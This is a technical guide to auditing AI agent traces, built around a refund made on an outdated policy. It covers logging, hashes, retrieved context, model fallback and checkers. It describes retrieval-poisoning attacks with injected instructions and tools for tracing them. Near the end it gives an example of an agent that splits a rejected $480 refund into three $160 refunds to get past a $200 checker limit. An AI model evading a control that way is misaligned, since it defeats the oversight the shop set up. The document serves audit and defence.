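A list of the files a command changed is better evidence. Claude Code can produce one for Bash commands that run in a Git repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. Anthropic calls the list best effort. It leaves out files that Git ignores, stops at 200 paths, and may include changes that another process made at the same time. It also covers only files in the repository, so a script that sends money without touching any files would produce an empty list. Claude Code makes no list for background commands. It passes the list to a hook, so a developer who wants the list in the audit log can write a hook that stores it.

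#### The receiving system's own ID

When an agent acts on an outside system, the best evidence of the action is usually the ID that system assigned, such as `rf_20931` in the refund run. The auditor can give this ID to the payment company and ask for the amount, time and account, and so check them without relying on the agent's log. The call ID can't be used this way unless the harness sent it to the payment company.

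Transaction IDs also show whether a retried call took effect twice. Suppose the refund call had timed out and the harness had retried it, leaving two `issue_refund` spans in the trace. Two different refund IDs would mean the customer received $960. The same ID in both spans would probably mean the payment company recognized the second call as a repeat and paid once.

Git allows a similar check for code because each saved change, or commit, has its own ID. Yang and colleagues asked 13 models to make a commit with quotation marks in its message, on a Windows setup known to alter commands. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the commit had the intended message in only 1 of 39 runs. An auditor who read only the commands would have found nothing wrong. With detailed tool logging on, Claude Code exports the ID of each successful commit, so the auditor can look up the message Git stored.

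### Previews and hashes instead of arguments

Arguments often contain personal data, and many systems leave them out of the trace by default. As a compromise, Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can record a short preview of the arguments and a SHA-256 hash of the full text next to the call ID, as it does for messages between agents. No known method works backward from a SHA-256 hash to the text.

Previews don't work very well for either short or long arguments. The refund's arguments, `{"amount":480,"order":"4417"}`, are 29 characters long, so a 40-character preview would include everything the shop had hoped to keep out of the log. For a long shell command, the same preview might end before the part that deletes a folder.

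An auditor can use a hash to confirm a value already known from another source. If the payment company's records show a refund of $480 on order 4417, the auditor can write out those arguments, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the trace. A match means the call contained exactly that order and amount.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a different amount, a different order of fields or a single extra space would each change the hash. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes signed records of tool calls and avoids the formatting problem by hashing a canonical form of the arguments, meaning one fixed way to write them. An auditor needs to know which form the developer used.

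Without a candidate value, the auditor can get nothing from the hash of a long, unpredictable text such as a customer's complaint. A refund amount is different, because there are so few possibilities. Between one cent and $500 there are 50,000 amounts, and a short program can try them all:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

for cents in range(1, 50_001):
    guess = f'{{"amount":{cents / 100:g},"order":"4417"}}'
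    if sha256(guess.encode()).hexdigest() == logged_hash:
        print(guess)
```

An ordinary laptop finishes this in about a second. If the order number is also unknown but has four digits, there are at most 500 million combinations, which take minutes to try. An auditor who has lost every other record of the amount can recover it this way, but so can anyone else with the log, so the shop should protect hashed refund amounts as carefully as plain ones.

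Signing the record does not help with this. In *Tool Receipts*, the agent's runtime signs each receipt with a secret key that the model lacks, so the model cannot forge one. But the receipt's hash of the arguments is still plain SHA-256, so the program above would work on it too. To hide the amount, the shop would have to use a secret key when computing that hash. Outsiders could then no longer test guesses, but the auditor couldn't either unless the shop handed over the key or ran the comparison for the auditor.

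## Retrieved context: what the model had in front of it

The arguments of a tool call show what the agent did. To judge whether the action was reasonable, an auditor also needs the text the model was given when it requested the call. In the refund run, that text is the complete input to model call 2.

### The parts of a model's input

The harness assembles a new input for every model call. The table shows the usual parts and where they go under OpenTelemetry's conventions:

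| Part of the input | In model call 2 | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The shop's standing instructions to its support agent | `gen_ai.system_instructions` |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameters of `issue_refund` and the other tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |
| Conversation history | The customer's message, the model's first reply, the order record | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
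| Retrieved passages | Version 3 of the refund policy | Usually `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Stored memory | None | No attribute of its own |
| Summary of older text | None, because the conversation is short | No attribute of its own |

Stored memory is the notes an agent saves in one conversation and reads in a later one. Memory and summaries normally appear among the messages or instructions, possibly unlabeled, so an auditor may mistake an old note for something the customer just wrote.

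The instructions attribute covers only instructions that the harness sends separately from the chat. If the harness puts them in the chat, they should be recorded with the other messages. An empty instructions attribute therefore doesn't mean the model had no instructions.

The model receives tool definitions as text, even though they look like technical settings. If the description of `issue_refund` included the words "no approval needed up to $500", it would work as a second refund policy. OpenTelemetry advises against recording full definitions by default because they can be large.

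An auditor can use the input token count to check roughly whether the log contains the whole input. If the logged text of a call comes to about 3,000 tokens and the span records 9,000, most of the input is missing. OpenTelemetry's count includes cached tokens, the part of the prompt that the provider has already processed and kept for reuse. Anthropic counts them separately in Claude Code's request events, so the auditor has to add `input_tokens`, `cache_read_tokens` and `cache_creation_tokens`. In a long session, `input_tokens` alone may be a small part of the total.

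Claude Code can also log each complete request, with the system prompt, messages and tools. It either attaches the request to a log event, which truncates long text, or writes the full request to a file. Each retry gets its own record, and since version 2.1.274 an ID links each response to the request that produced it.

### What a retrieval span records

A search of a document store has its own kind of span in OpenTelemetry's conventions. If the shop had turned on the optional content, the policy retrieval might contain these attributes:

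```json
{
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "retrieval",
  "gen_ai.data_source.id": "shop-policies",
  "gen_ai.retrieval.query.text": "refund limit and approval",
  "gen_ai.retrieval.documents": [
    {"id": "refund-policy", "score": 0.91},
    {"id": "returns-faq", "score": 0.78},
    {"id": "gift-cards", "score": 0.52}
  ]
}
```

The query text often differs from what the user typed, because the model or the harness may write its own. If the query here had been "return shipping", the search could have missed the refund policy, and the fault would lie in the query rather than the document store.

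The data source ID, such as `shop-policies`, should match the name the agent's own system uses, which may differ from the database's name. To find the documents, the auditor needs the configuration that connected `shop-policies` to a database when the agent ran.

A score measures how closely a document matches the query, not whether it is true or current. Versions 3 and 4 of the refund policy may differ in only a few words and so score almost the same. Search systems also calculate scores differently, so an auditor can't compare a 0.91 from one with a 0.91 from another.

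The document ID may refer to a whole document even if the search returned only one passage from it. For a 60-page policy manual, the auditor would have to guess which page the model received.

### Retrieved, in the prompt, or influential

A retrieval span shows that a search returned a document. The model relied on that document only if the harness also put the passage in the prompt and the passage affected the reply, which an auditor can easily overlook.

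A harness may leave a retrieved passage out of the prompt because the prompt is nearly full or because a second filter rejects the passage. The input of the model call shows which passages the model received. A passage can also reach a prompt without its own retrieval span, as version 3 reached the checker through the support agent.

It is harder to establish whether a retrieved passage influenced the model. Suppose order 4417 cost $480. The model may have proposed a $480 refund because the customer wanted the money back, and it might have done the same with no policy in the prompt. The refund is consistent with the $500 limit in version 3, but that doesn't prove the passage led the model to propose it.

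An auditor with the complete input and access to the same model can test whether the retrieved passage mattered by resending the input of model call 2, perhaps twenty times unchanged and twenty times with version 4 in place of version 3. If most runs with version 4 produce a request for a person's approval and none with version 3 do, the passage very probably mattered. The auditor doesn't run the tool call in the model's output, so the test moves no money.

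### Why a document ID is not enough

Suppose the shop notices the outdated policy a week after the refund and overwrites it with version 4, keeping the same ID. A month later, an auditor finds `refund-policy` in the retrieval span and opens the document, which requires a person to approve any refund over $200. The log contains no such approval, so the auditor concludes that the model ignored the rule and that the checker then made the same mistake.

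Both followed the text they were given. The shop might replace the model or rewrite its instructions without asking how an outdated policy stayed in the retrieval store.

OpenTelemetry asks for at least an ID and a score for each document, so developers are free to add a version number or a hash. They can also keep the text itself, or a snapshot of the index, which is the searchable copy of the document store. These records establish different things:

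| Record | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Document ID only | Which document to open today | What it said on the day of the refund |
| Full text of the passage | What the search returned | Whether the store also held a newer version |
| Hash, with a store that keeps old versions | Which version the search returned | Whether the search could have found a newer one |
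| Snapshot of the index | What the search could have returned, and in what order | Whether the passage reached the prompt |

The simplest remedy is to log the full text of the retrieved passage, which remains available if the document store disappears. The text is best kept in the recorded input of the model call, since a copy there also shows that the passage reached the prompt. But the log then contains any personal or confidential information in the passage.

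A SHA-256 hash of the retrieved text takes only 32 bytes, and the auditor can identify the text by hashing each stored version and looking for a match. This fails if the shop has deleted the old version, or if the harness hashed a three-paragraph passage and the auditor hashes the whole document. A version number is easier to use, but unlike a hash, it wouldn't reveal that someone had edited version 3 without changing the number.

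The auditor could rerun the query on a snapshot to learn whether version 4 ranked below version 3 or was missing from the index. If it ranked lower, the shop should remove old versions from the index. If it was missing, the shop has to find out why nobody added it. The rerun needs the same search software and settings. Daily snapshots of a large store take up a lot of space, but a dated record of every addition, change and deletion would take up less and would let the auditor rebuild the index for a given day.

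For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping content in separate storage and putting references to it on the spans. This allows stricter access controls, but OpenTelemetry hasn't yet documented a common way to write the references. The stored files also need protection against changes. If anyone can overwrite a file, a reference to it, like a document ID, can't establish what the model was given.

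### When a summary replaces the history

When a conversation grows long, the harness may summarize the older part, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. The model then works from the summary, even if the log still contains the original messages. An auditor who finds a customer's instruction early in the trace may wrongly assume that the model could still read it at the end.

Claude Code's `compaction` event records what triggered the compaction, how long it took, whether it succeeded, and approximate token counts before and after, but not the summary it produced. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes a similar span, with only counts and a few labels, for the company's agents in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. The Office traces also leave out the text of the model's replies.

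Suppose a customer writes early in a long chat, "I'm keeping the charger, so only refund the laptop." The harness later summarizes the chat, and the agent refunds the whole order. The log shows that summarizing cut the input from 180,000 tokens to 12,000, but not whether the summary kept the sentence about the charger. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the shop has to improve its summaries or the model failed to follow a condition that was in its prompt.

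In Claude Code, an auditor may be able to recover the summary from other records. The model request that produces it is labeled `compact`, and if the company logs replies, the text should be in the `assistant_response` event with that label. The next complete request should also contain the summary. Claude Code sometimes prepares a summary in the background before it is needed, so the text may appear in the log well before the compaction event. Part of a Codex summary is encrypted, so even a complete log would not fully reveal it.

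### Logging every input or only the additions

Full inputs take up a lot of space because each one repeats most of the one before. Suppose a run has n model calls, the first input has B tokens, and each later input adds d tokens of replies, tool results and retrieved text. The input to call k then has B + (k − 1)d tokens, and the totals are:

```text
Every full input:   nB + dn(n − 1)/2
Additions only:     B + d(n − 1)
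```

With B = 10,000 and d = 3,000, the number of stored tokens grows as follows:

| Model calls | Every full input | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 235,000 | 37,000 |
| 40 | 2,740,000 | 127,000 |
| 80 | 10,280,000 | 247,000 |

At roughly four bytes per token of English text, the 40-call run takes 11 megabytes if logged in full, or half a megabyte if only the additions are logged. A company with 100,000 such runs a day would store about 1.1 terabytes of full logs daily, or 51 gigabytes of additions. Doubling the length of a run nearly quadruples the size of a full log but only about doubles the size of a log of additions.

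The total size of the additions equals the size of the last full input. If the harness only appends text, the last call's input contains all the earlier inputs, and an auditor can recover each one by cutting the text at the right place.

To rebuild the input of call 25 from additions, a program takes the first input and appends the next 24 additions in order. For this to work, the log must meet several conditions:

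- It contains the complete first input, including the system instructions and tool definitions.
- No addition is missing. A gap at call 7 makes every later input wrong, whereas with full logging it affects only call 7.
- The order is clear. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts when a new process resumes a session, so Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the numbers only to break ties.
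- It records every change that was not an addition, such as a summary, a shortened tool result or a new list of tools.
- It keeps each subagent's additions separate from its parent's.

Logging only the additions to each input is safer if developers also log a hash of the full input, which lets the auditor check the rebuilt version. The hashes for 40 calls take 1,280 bytes.

Another way is to store each message once under its hash and to log, for each call, the list of hashes that made up its input. If the harness replaces thirty messages with a summary, the next list is shorter. If each of the 40 calls added one message, the lists would contain 820 hashes in total, or about 26 kilobytes. Claude Code does something similar with its system prompt in a detailed tracing mode meant for debugging. It logs the prompt when a session first uses it, and again after a change or a compaction.

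### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers have mostly used deliberate attacks to test methods for finding the passage behind a bad answer, because they know which passages they planted. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a tool for finding such passages. In its experiments, an attacker adds five texts per question to a large document collection so that a question-answering system gives a particular wrong answer. In two of the three attacks, the texts present the wrong answer as information, and in the third they contain an instruction to give it.

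RAGForensics starts from the question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the five best-matching texts and asks a model whether each one is written to induce that answer. It sets aside the texts the model flags and searches again until it has at least five that the model has classified as harmless. The researchers tested it against the three attacks on three collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. In every combination, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of all planted texts and at most 1.2% of those with injected instructions. A simpler method, asking the answering model which passages it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the texts that presented the wrong answer as information.

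RAGForensics did much worse on other attacks. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against Phantom, an attack that makes the system refuse to answer, and found that it missed 79% of planted texts in one collection and 87% in another. They attribute the misses to instructions inside the planted texts that misled the model judging them.

Their own tool, RAGOrigin, uses calculated scores instead of a model's verdict. For each candidate text, it measures:

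- how closely the text matches the question in the search system
- how well a model can predict the question after reading the text
- how likely the model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that text

RAGOrigin averages the three scores, splits the candidates into two groups, and treats the group with the higher average as suspect. In the main tests, with nine attacks on five collections, it missed at most about 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also check whether the document store caused the error by asking the model the same question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check correctly identified 97% of errors that no attack had caused.

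An auditor should not expect the same accuracy in a case like the refund. Both tools search the document store as it is during the investigation, not the passages in a log. The shop overwrote version 3, so no search of the current store would find it. The RAGOrigin paper tested a store that had changed since the wrong answer, but only by adding ten new texts per question, and the planted texts were still there. The shop's policy was also a single honest document that had gone out of date, rather than five texts written to deceive.

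Other methods start from the prompt, so an auditor with a logged prompt can use them even after the store has changed. *TracLLM* (2025) gives a general framework for finding the texts in a long prompt that led to a wrong answer. *AttnTrace* (2025) does this with attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that reflect how much it uses each part of the text. Companies that use a model through a provider's service usually can't see those weights, so the auditor would have to run a different model on the same prompt.

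#### Several sources for one action

RAGOrigin handles a single question and answer, but an agent's action can draw on several earlier steps. For the refund, an auditor should be able to trace the $480 to the order record and the lack of human approval to the policy passage.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. The questions cover the policy behind an action, the origin of an argument, the spread of an error and the source of unsafe behavior. A model drafted the reference answers and people checked them.

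Liu and colleagues' method gives the recorded steps, the action and the question to three small models, which each rank the earlier steps. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, another model chooses among the top candidates. On 1,041 test questions, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested. Newer models may do better. At this accuracy, an auditor could use the method to decide which steps to read first, but more than a third of its answers would be wrong. Liu and colleagues also caution that a correct answer describes the visible record and does not establish what caused the action inside the model.

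Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by recording sources while the agent runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* cites Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks where the values in sensitive tool arguments came from. Such tracking could link the 480 in `issue_refund` to the order record. It would probably not link the call to the outdated policy, because the policy supplied none of the call's values.

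## Which model answered: version identifiers and configuration

An auditor who has the complete input to model call 2 can resend it to test whether the outdated policy led to the refund. The test is informative only if the input goes to the model that originally answered, and a trace can easily record the wrong model. Suppose the shop's harness logs the model name it puts in each request. The log then lists Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, for all four model calls, even though Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered call 2.

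### The requested model and the model that replied

OpenTelemetry records the exact model name in the request as `gen_ai.request.model` and the exact name of the model that replied as `gen_ai.response.model`. In its examples, the request names `gpt-4` and the reply comes from `gpt-4-0613`, so the response attribute can be more precise even when nothing unusual has happened.

The requested model name is easier to see than the one returned in the reply, because OpenTelemetry recommends putting it in the span's name, as in `chat claude-fable-5`, where an auditor will find it in the printed tree. It is also available to the harness before the call starts, so a call that times out may have only the requested name.

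The two names can differ because the request used an alias, a proxy passed it to another model, or the provider's safeguards rerouted it. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and then run another company's model. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider attribute may then differ from the actual provider, and suggests looking at the model names and the server address. `gen_ai.response.model` is only what the server reported, so if a proxy rewrites the name in the reply, the trace will contain the rewritten name.

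An agent's own span can have both attributes too, but OpenTelemetry allows only one model name in each. If the agent used two models, the auditor has to look at the individual model calls.

### Aliases and fixed versions

A version identifier always refers to the same model, while a provider can point an alias to a new model. An auditor often can't tell the two apart by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates from its identifiers with the next generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version.

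| Name in the log | Kind | Model it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Fixed version | One snapshot |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Alias | The newest snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Fixed version | One snapshot |
| `opus` (in Claude Code) | Alias | The latest Opus model |
| `best` (in Claude Code) | Alias | A Fable model if the user has access, otherwise the same model as `opus` |
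| `gpt-5.6` | Alias | `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `chat-latest` | Alias | The latest model in ChatGPT |

Two employees of the same company who both use the `best` setting in Anthropic's Claude Code could get different models on the same day.

An auditor can sometimes resolve an alias from the date of the call. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company released `chat-latest` on May 28, 2026, and moved it to new snapshots on June 24, August 6 and October 7. For a call on one of those days, the date alone isn't enough to identify the snapshot. The uncertainty lasts longer for Anthropic's aliases, because in 2025 Anthropic said only that it typically moved them within a week of a new release.

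The same fixed version can also have several names. Amazon's Bedrock service calls the September 2025 snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`, and Google Cloud puts an `@` before the date. A script that checks for exact matches would report a change of model when a company had only switched cloud providers.

### When a safeguard reroutes a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, programs that check requests for certain subjects. The *System Card* (2026) lists these subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app switches to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and tells the user. Claude Code also switches automatically.

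The API switches models automatically only if the developer asks for it. By default, it blocks the request and gives a reason. The blocked request still returns HTTP status 200 (success), so a monitor that counts only HTTP errors will miss it.

In the refund run, the shop has turned on automatic fallback, and order 4417 is a $480 home genetics kit. Model call 1 contains only the customer's message. The kit's description enters the prompt for model call 2 with the order record, and the biology classifier flags it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that beneficial life sciences work can trigger this classifier. It also documents the reply that the harness would receive, in which three parts reveal the fallback:

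| Part of the reply | What it records | Value for model call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | The model that answered | `claude-opus-4-8` |
| Fallback block in `content` | The switch and the reason for it | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, refusal category `bio` |
| `usage.iterations` | Every attempt | A `message` entry for Fable 5, then a `fallback_message` entry for Opus 4.8 |

The shop's harness received all of this but did not log it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that analytics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

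#### Fallbacks without a fallback block

After a fallback, the API remembers for about an hour which model served the conversation, and usually sends later requests straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Model call 4 continues the support agent's conversation, so it would probably go to Opus 4.8 as well. The checker has its own conversation, which would stay on Fable 5 unless its prompt also triggered a classifier. The shop's log has the same name in all four rows, but the models that replied would be:

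| Call | Requested | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| Model call 2 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, after a refusal |
| Model call 3 (checker) | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| Model call 4 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, by sticky routing |

The reply to model call 4 would have no fallback block, because no model declined that request. Streamed replies, which reach the harness piece by piece, have a different problem. Their opening event names a model, and if the classifier intervenes later, that name is already out of date:

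| What happened in a streamed reply | Model in the opening event | Fallback block | `fallback_message` entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | No | No |
| Fable 5 declined before writing anything | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 declined partway through | Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Sticky routing | Opus 4.8 | No | Yes |

When Fable 5 declines partway through a stream, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text, so two models wrote the reply. Tracing software that copies the model name from the opening event will attribute the whole reply to Fable 5.

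The `fallback_message` entry is the most reliable sign that a fallback model was tried, but it appears even if the last fallback model also refused, so an auditor should check the stop reason too. The entry matters more for logs from June 2026, because Bricken and colleagues wrote at launch that a stream declined before any output would contain no fallback event.

A fallback can also change the model's input and settings. Opus 4.8 can't read Fable 5's earlier reasoning blocks, so the API drops them from the conversation. The developer can give the fallback model its own output limit, reasoning settings and speed. To repeat call 2 exactly, the auditor would need those values as well as the model's name.

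If the shop recorded only the name of the model it requested, its bills may show whether another model answered. Anthropic charges each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it, and its *Claude Platform release notes* describe a usage report that customers can break down by model. Charges for Opus 4.8 on a day when the shop requested only Fable 5 would show that fallbacks had occurred, though probably not in which runs.

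#### Covert changes to Fable 5

For a short time after launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards changed the model's replies without switching models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), when Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, Anthropic would limit its effectiveness rather than fall back to another model. Users would not see the change, which could be an altered prompt, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations, or a small trained modification.

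In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests from researchers, the company said it would make the safeguard visible, and by June 11 the system card described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Replies from those first days presumably named Fable 5, since no other model was involved. If so, even a customer who logged every field could not have told whether a poor answer was due to the safeguard.

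### Prompts, settings and harness builds

The model's name fixes only part of an agent's behavior. To compare two runs, or repeat one, an auditor also needs:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent version | `gen_ai.agent.version`, which helps only if the developer changes it with every release |
| Prompt version | The text of the standing instructions, or a hash of it |
| Tool definitions | The names, descriptions and parameters the model received |
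| Harness build | The version of the harness and of the libraries it uses to call the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar values, which control how randomly the server picks each word |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model should reason before it answers |

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions has attributes for temperature and other sampling settings on model spans, but none for reasoning effort, so developers have to add their own.

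Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 show how much these items matter. Users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to these changes, which were made to the product around the model, and says the API was unaffected.

| Period (2026) | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent to users |
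| March 26 to April 10 | A bug discarded older reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 to April 20 | New instructions limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Scores fell 3% in one evaluation |

An auditor comparing a run from March 3 with one from March 5 could find the same model name and user prompt. A change in the default effort level between the runs would be visible only if the log recorded the level that applied to each. A log that records settings only when a user changes them would show no effort level for either run.

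The bug is harder to find in a log because Claude Code sent the API an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The logged messages could have looked complete even though the model never received all of them. The auditor would also need that instruction, or at least the build number, since Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, and the company took over a week to find the cause.

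### Why the same model can behave differently

The provider's servers can affect the reply even when the model and configuration stay the same. Anthropic says it never updates a published version's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. But it sometimes changes the software that routes requests, checks them for safety and picks each word.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in that software, which overlapped in August and September 2025:

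| Fault | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
| Output corruption | Replies contained Thai or Chinese characters in English text, or obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 25–28, and to Sonnet 4 until September 2 |
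| Compiler bug | The server sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5 until September 4, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

A trace would have given the right model name during all three faults, but the time of the call and the server's address would have been more useful. The output corruption and the compiler bug did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms, and on Amazon Bedrock the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. An auditor who knew that a call had gone through Bedrock could therefore rule out the first two faults and nearly rule out the third.

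The percentages can mislead an auditor who applies them to a single run, because the routing was sticky. A conversation that reached a wrong server once was likely to return to it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the affected conversations, which makes a customer's own log more valuable as evidence.

OpenAI had a similar case after it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI, it fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. The model names did not change. If an agent running on one of these models misread a photographed receipt on September 24, and the same model read it correctly when an auditor tried again a week later, the bug would be a likely explanation.

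#### Random choice and rounding

Replies also vary when nothing is broken. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the developer sets the temperature to zero, the server should always pick the most probable word, but small differences in the calculation can still change the reply.

The same model can give different replies to the same request because of rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the server adds numbers. If "approve" and "escalate" are almost equally probable, a difference in the last decimal place can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that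 word.

Anthropic found a more serious version of this problem in December 2024. Parts of its software used different levels of numerical precision and produced different results for which word was most probable, so the server occasionally dropped the most probable word at temperature zero. During the compiler bug of 2025, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. An auditor who resends an input should therefore do so many times, because one different reply doesn't show that the log is wrong or that the model has changed.

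### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A proxy or a hosting company could report one model and run a cheaper one. An auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing how often each gives a particular answer. Asking the model for its name is not a reliable check, because the operator can put any name in the prompt. If the model's weights are published, the auditor can run the trusted copy. For Claude or GPT, the auditor can compare a proxy with the developer's own API, but has no independent copy to check the developer against.

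The number of requests depends on how much the answers differ:

```text
n = 10.5 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²
```

Here n is the number of requests to send to each side, p is the share of the trusted copy's replies that contain the chosen answer, and q is the same share for the API. The factor 10.5 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the real model gives the answer 90% of the time and the cheaper one 60%, the test needs:

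| Requests the API sends to the cheaper model | Requests needed on each side |
|---|---|
| All | 39 |
| 10% | about 2,400 |
| 1% | about 213,000 |

The test easily detects a substitution that affects every request, but it is nearly useless when only a few requests are affected. Using more varied prompts would improve it, as would choosing prompts on the right subject. Fable 5's classifiers react to content, so a thousand questions about the weather might never trigger a fallback that a few questions about genetics would. Some APIs also return the probability of each word, which provides more information per request, but OpenAI does not offer this for GPT-6 Astra.

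A test like this shows only what the API serves that day, so it can't establish which model answered the refund call a month earlier. A shop that wants evidence for later disputes could send the same prompts every day and keep the replies.

### Reading, replaying and rerunning a trace

An auditor can use a trace in three ways, and the later rows of this table need more than the earlier ones:

| Use | What runs again | What the auditor needs |
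|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing | The logged content and version names |
| Replay with stored tool results | The model | The exact inputs and settings, the model that replied, and every tool result |
| Live rerun | The model and the tools | The same inputs and settings, working tools, and outside data in its original state |

In a replay, the harness sends the first input to the model again. When the model requests a tool, the harness returns the result from the trace instead of running the tool. This works as long as the model makes the same requests as before. If it asks for the customer's earlier orders, which the original run never looked up, the trace contains no result for that request, and the auditor has to stop the replay or invent a result.

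Rerunning the refund live would issue a second payment unless the shop had a test account. The rerun would also search a document store that now contains version 4 of the policy. If the agent then asked a person for approval, the auditor would know that the shop had fixed the problem but would learn little about the original decision.

Both methods depend on a model that the provider can withdraw. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced an August 10 shutdown date for `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. After that date, an auditor could still read a trace from either model but could not replay it. A newer model's reply to the same input would be weak evidence of why the old one acted as it did. Providers can also withdraw settings. Anthropic scheduled fast mode for Opus 4.8 to be removed on November 30, 2026, after which a request that repeats a logged `speed: "fast"` returns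 an error.

The auditor can still test the harness after a model is no longer available, by feeding it the model's stored replies and the stored tool results. This would reveal, for example, whether a currency hook turns a $48 refund into $480. The test requires the old harness build and a trace with the complete replies.

In the refund case, the auditor should send the input of call 2 directly to `claude-opus-4-8`. A request to Fable 5 would reach Opus 4.8 only if the classifier flagged the genetics kit again, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier since. If Fable 5 answered this time and asked for human approval, an auditor with the shop's log would probably attribute the original refund to chance, even if Opus 4.8 would issue the refund every time.

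## Verification steps, approvals and the agent's own account

The shop's checker should have stopped the $480 refund on order 4417, whichever model proposed it. Instead, the checker approved the refund, and its span ended without an error. An auditor now has to decide how much weight to give that approval.

### What a recorded check must contain

A span named `checker` with no error shows that something called a checker ran. It doesn't show what the checker looked at, or even whether it approved. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* documents a fuller record for guardrails, which are checks that can allow, block or change what an agent reads or does. Most of what an auditor needs has a field:

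| What to record | In the refund run | Microsoft's fields |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker checked, and in which version | A $480 refund on order 4417 | `targetType`, `targetId`, `contentInputHash` |
| Who or what checked it | The checker subagent, running Fable 5 | `guardianName`, `guardianVersion`, `guardianProviderName` |
| The criterion | Refund policy, version 3 | `policyId`, `policyName`, `policyVersion` |
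| The result | Approved, because $480 is under $500 | `decisionType`, `decisionCode`, `decisionReason` |
| What the agent did next | Ran `issue_refund` for $480 | None |

Microsoft requires only the target type and the decision, so a valid record could contain only "model input, allowed". No field records whether the checker was a program, a model or a person, so the auditor may have to guess from the checker's name.

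A check covers only the version the checker received. If a hook changed $48 to $480 after the approval, the trace would contain a genuine approval and a wrong payment. Comparing a hash of the approved arguments with a hash of the executed ones would expose the change, provided the developer formatted both sets of arguments the same way before hashing them.

An auditor has to read later spans to find out what the agent did after a check. Suppose a checker enforces a $200 limit on refunds and rejects a request for $480, and the agent then requests three refunds of $160. Each of these passes, and every record is accurate. The auditor will notice that the agent got around the limit only by reading the rejection together with the three approvals.

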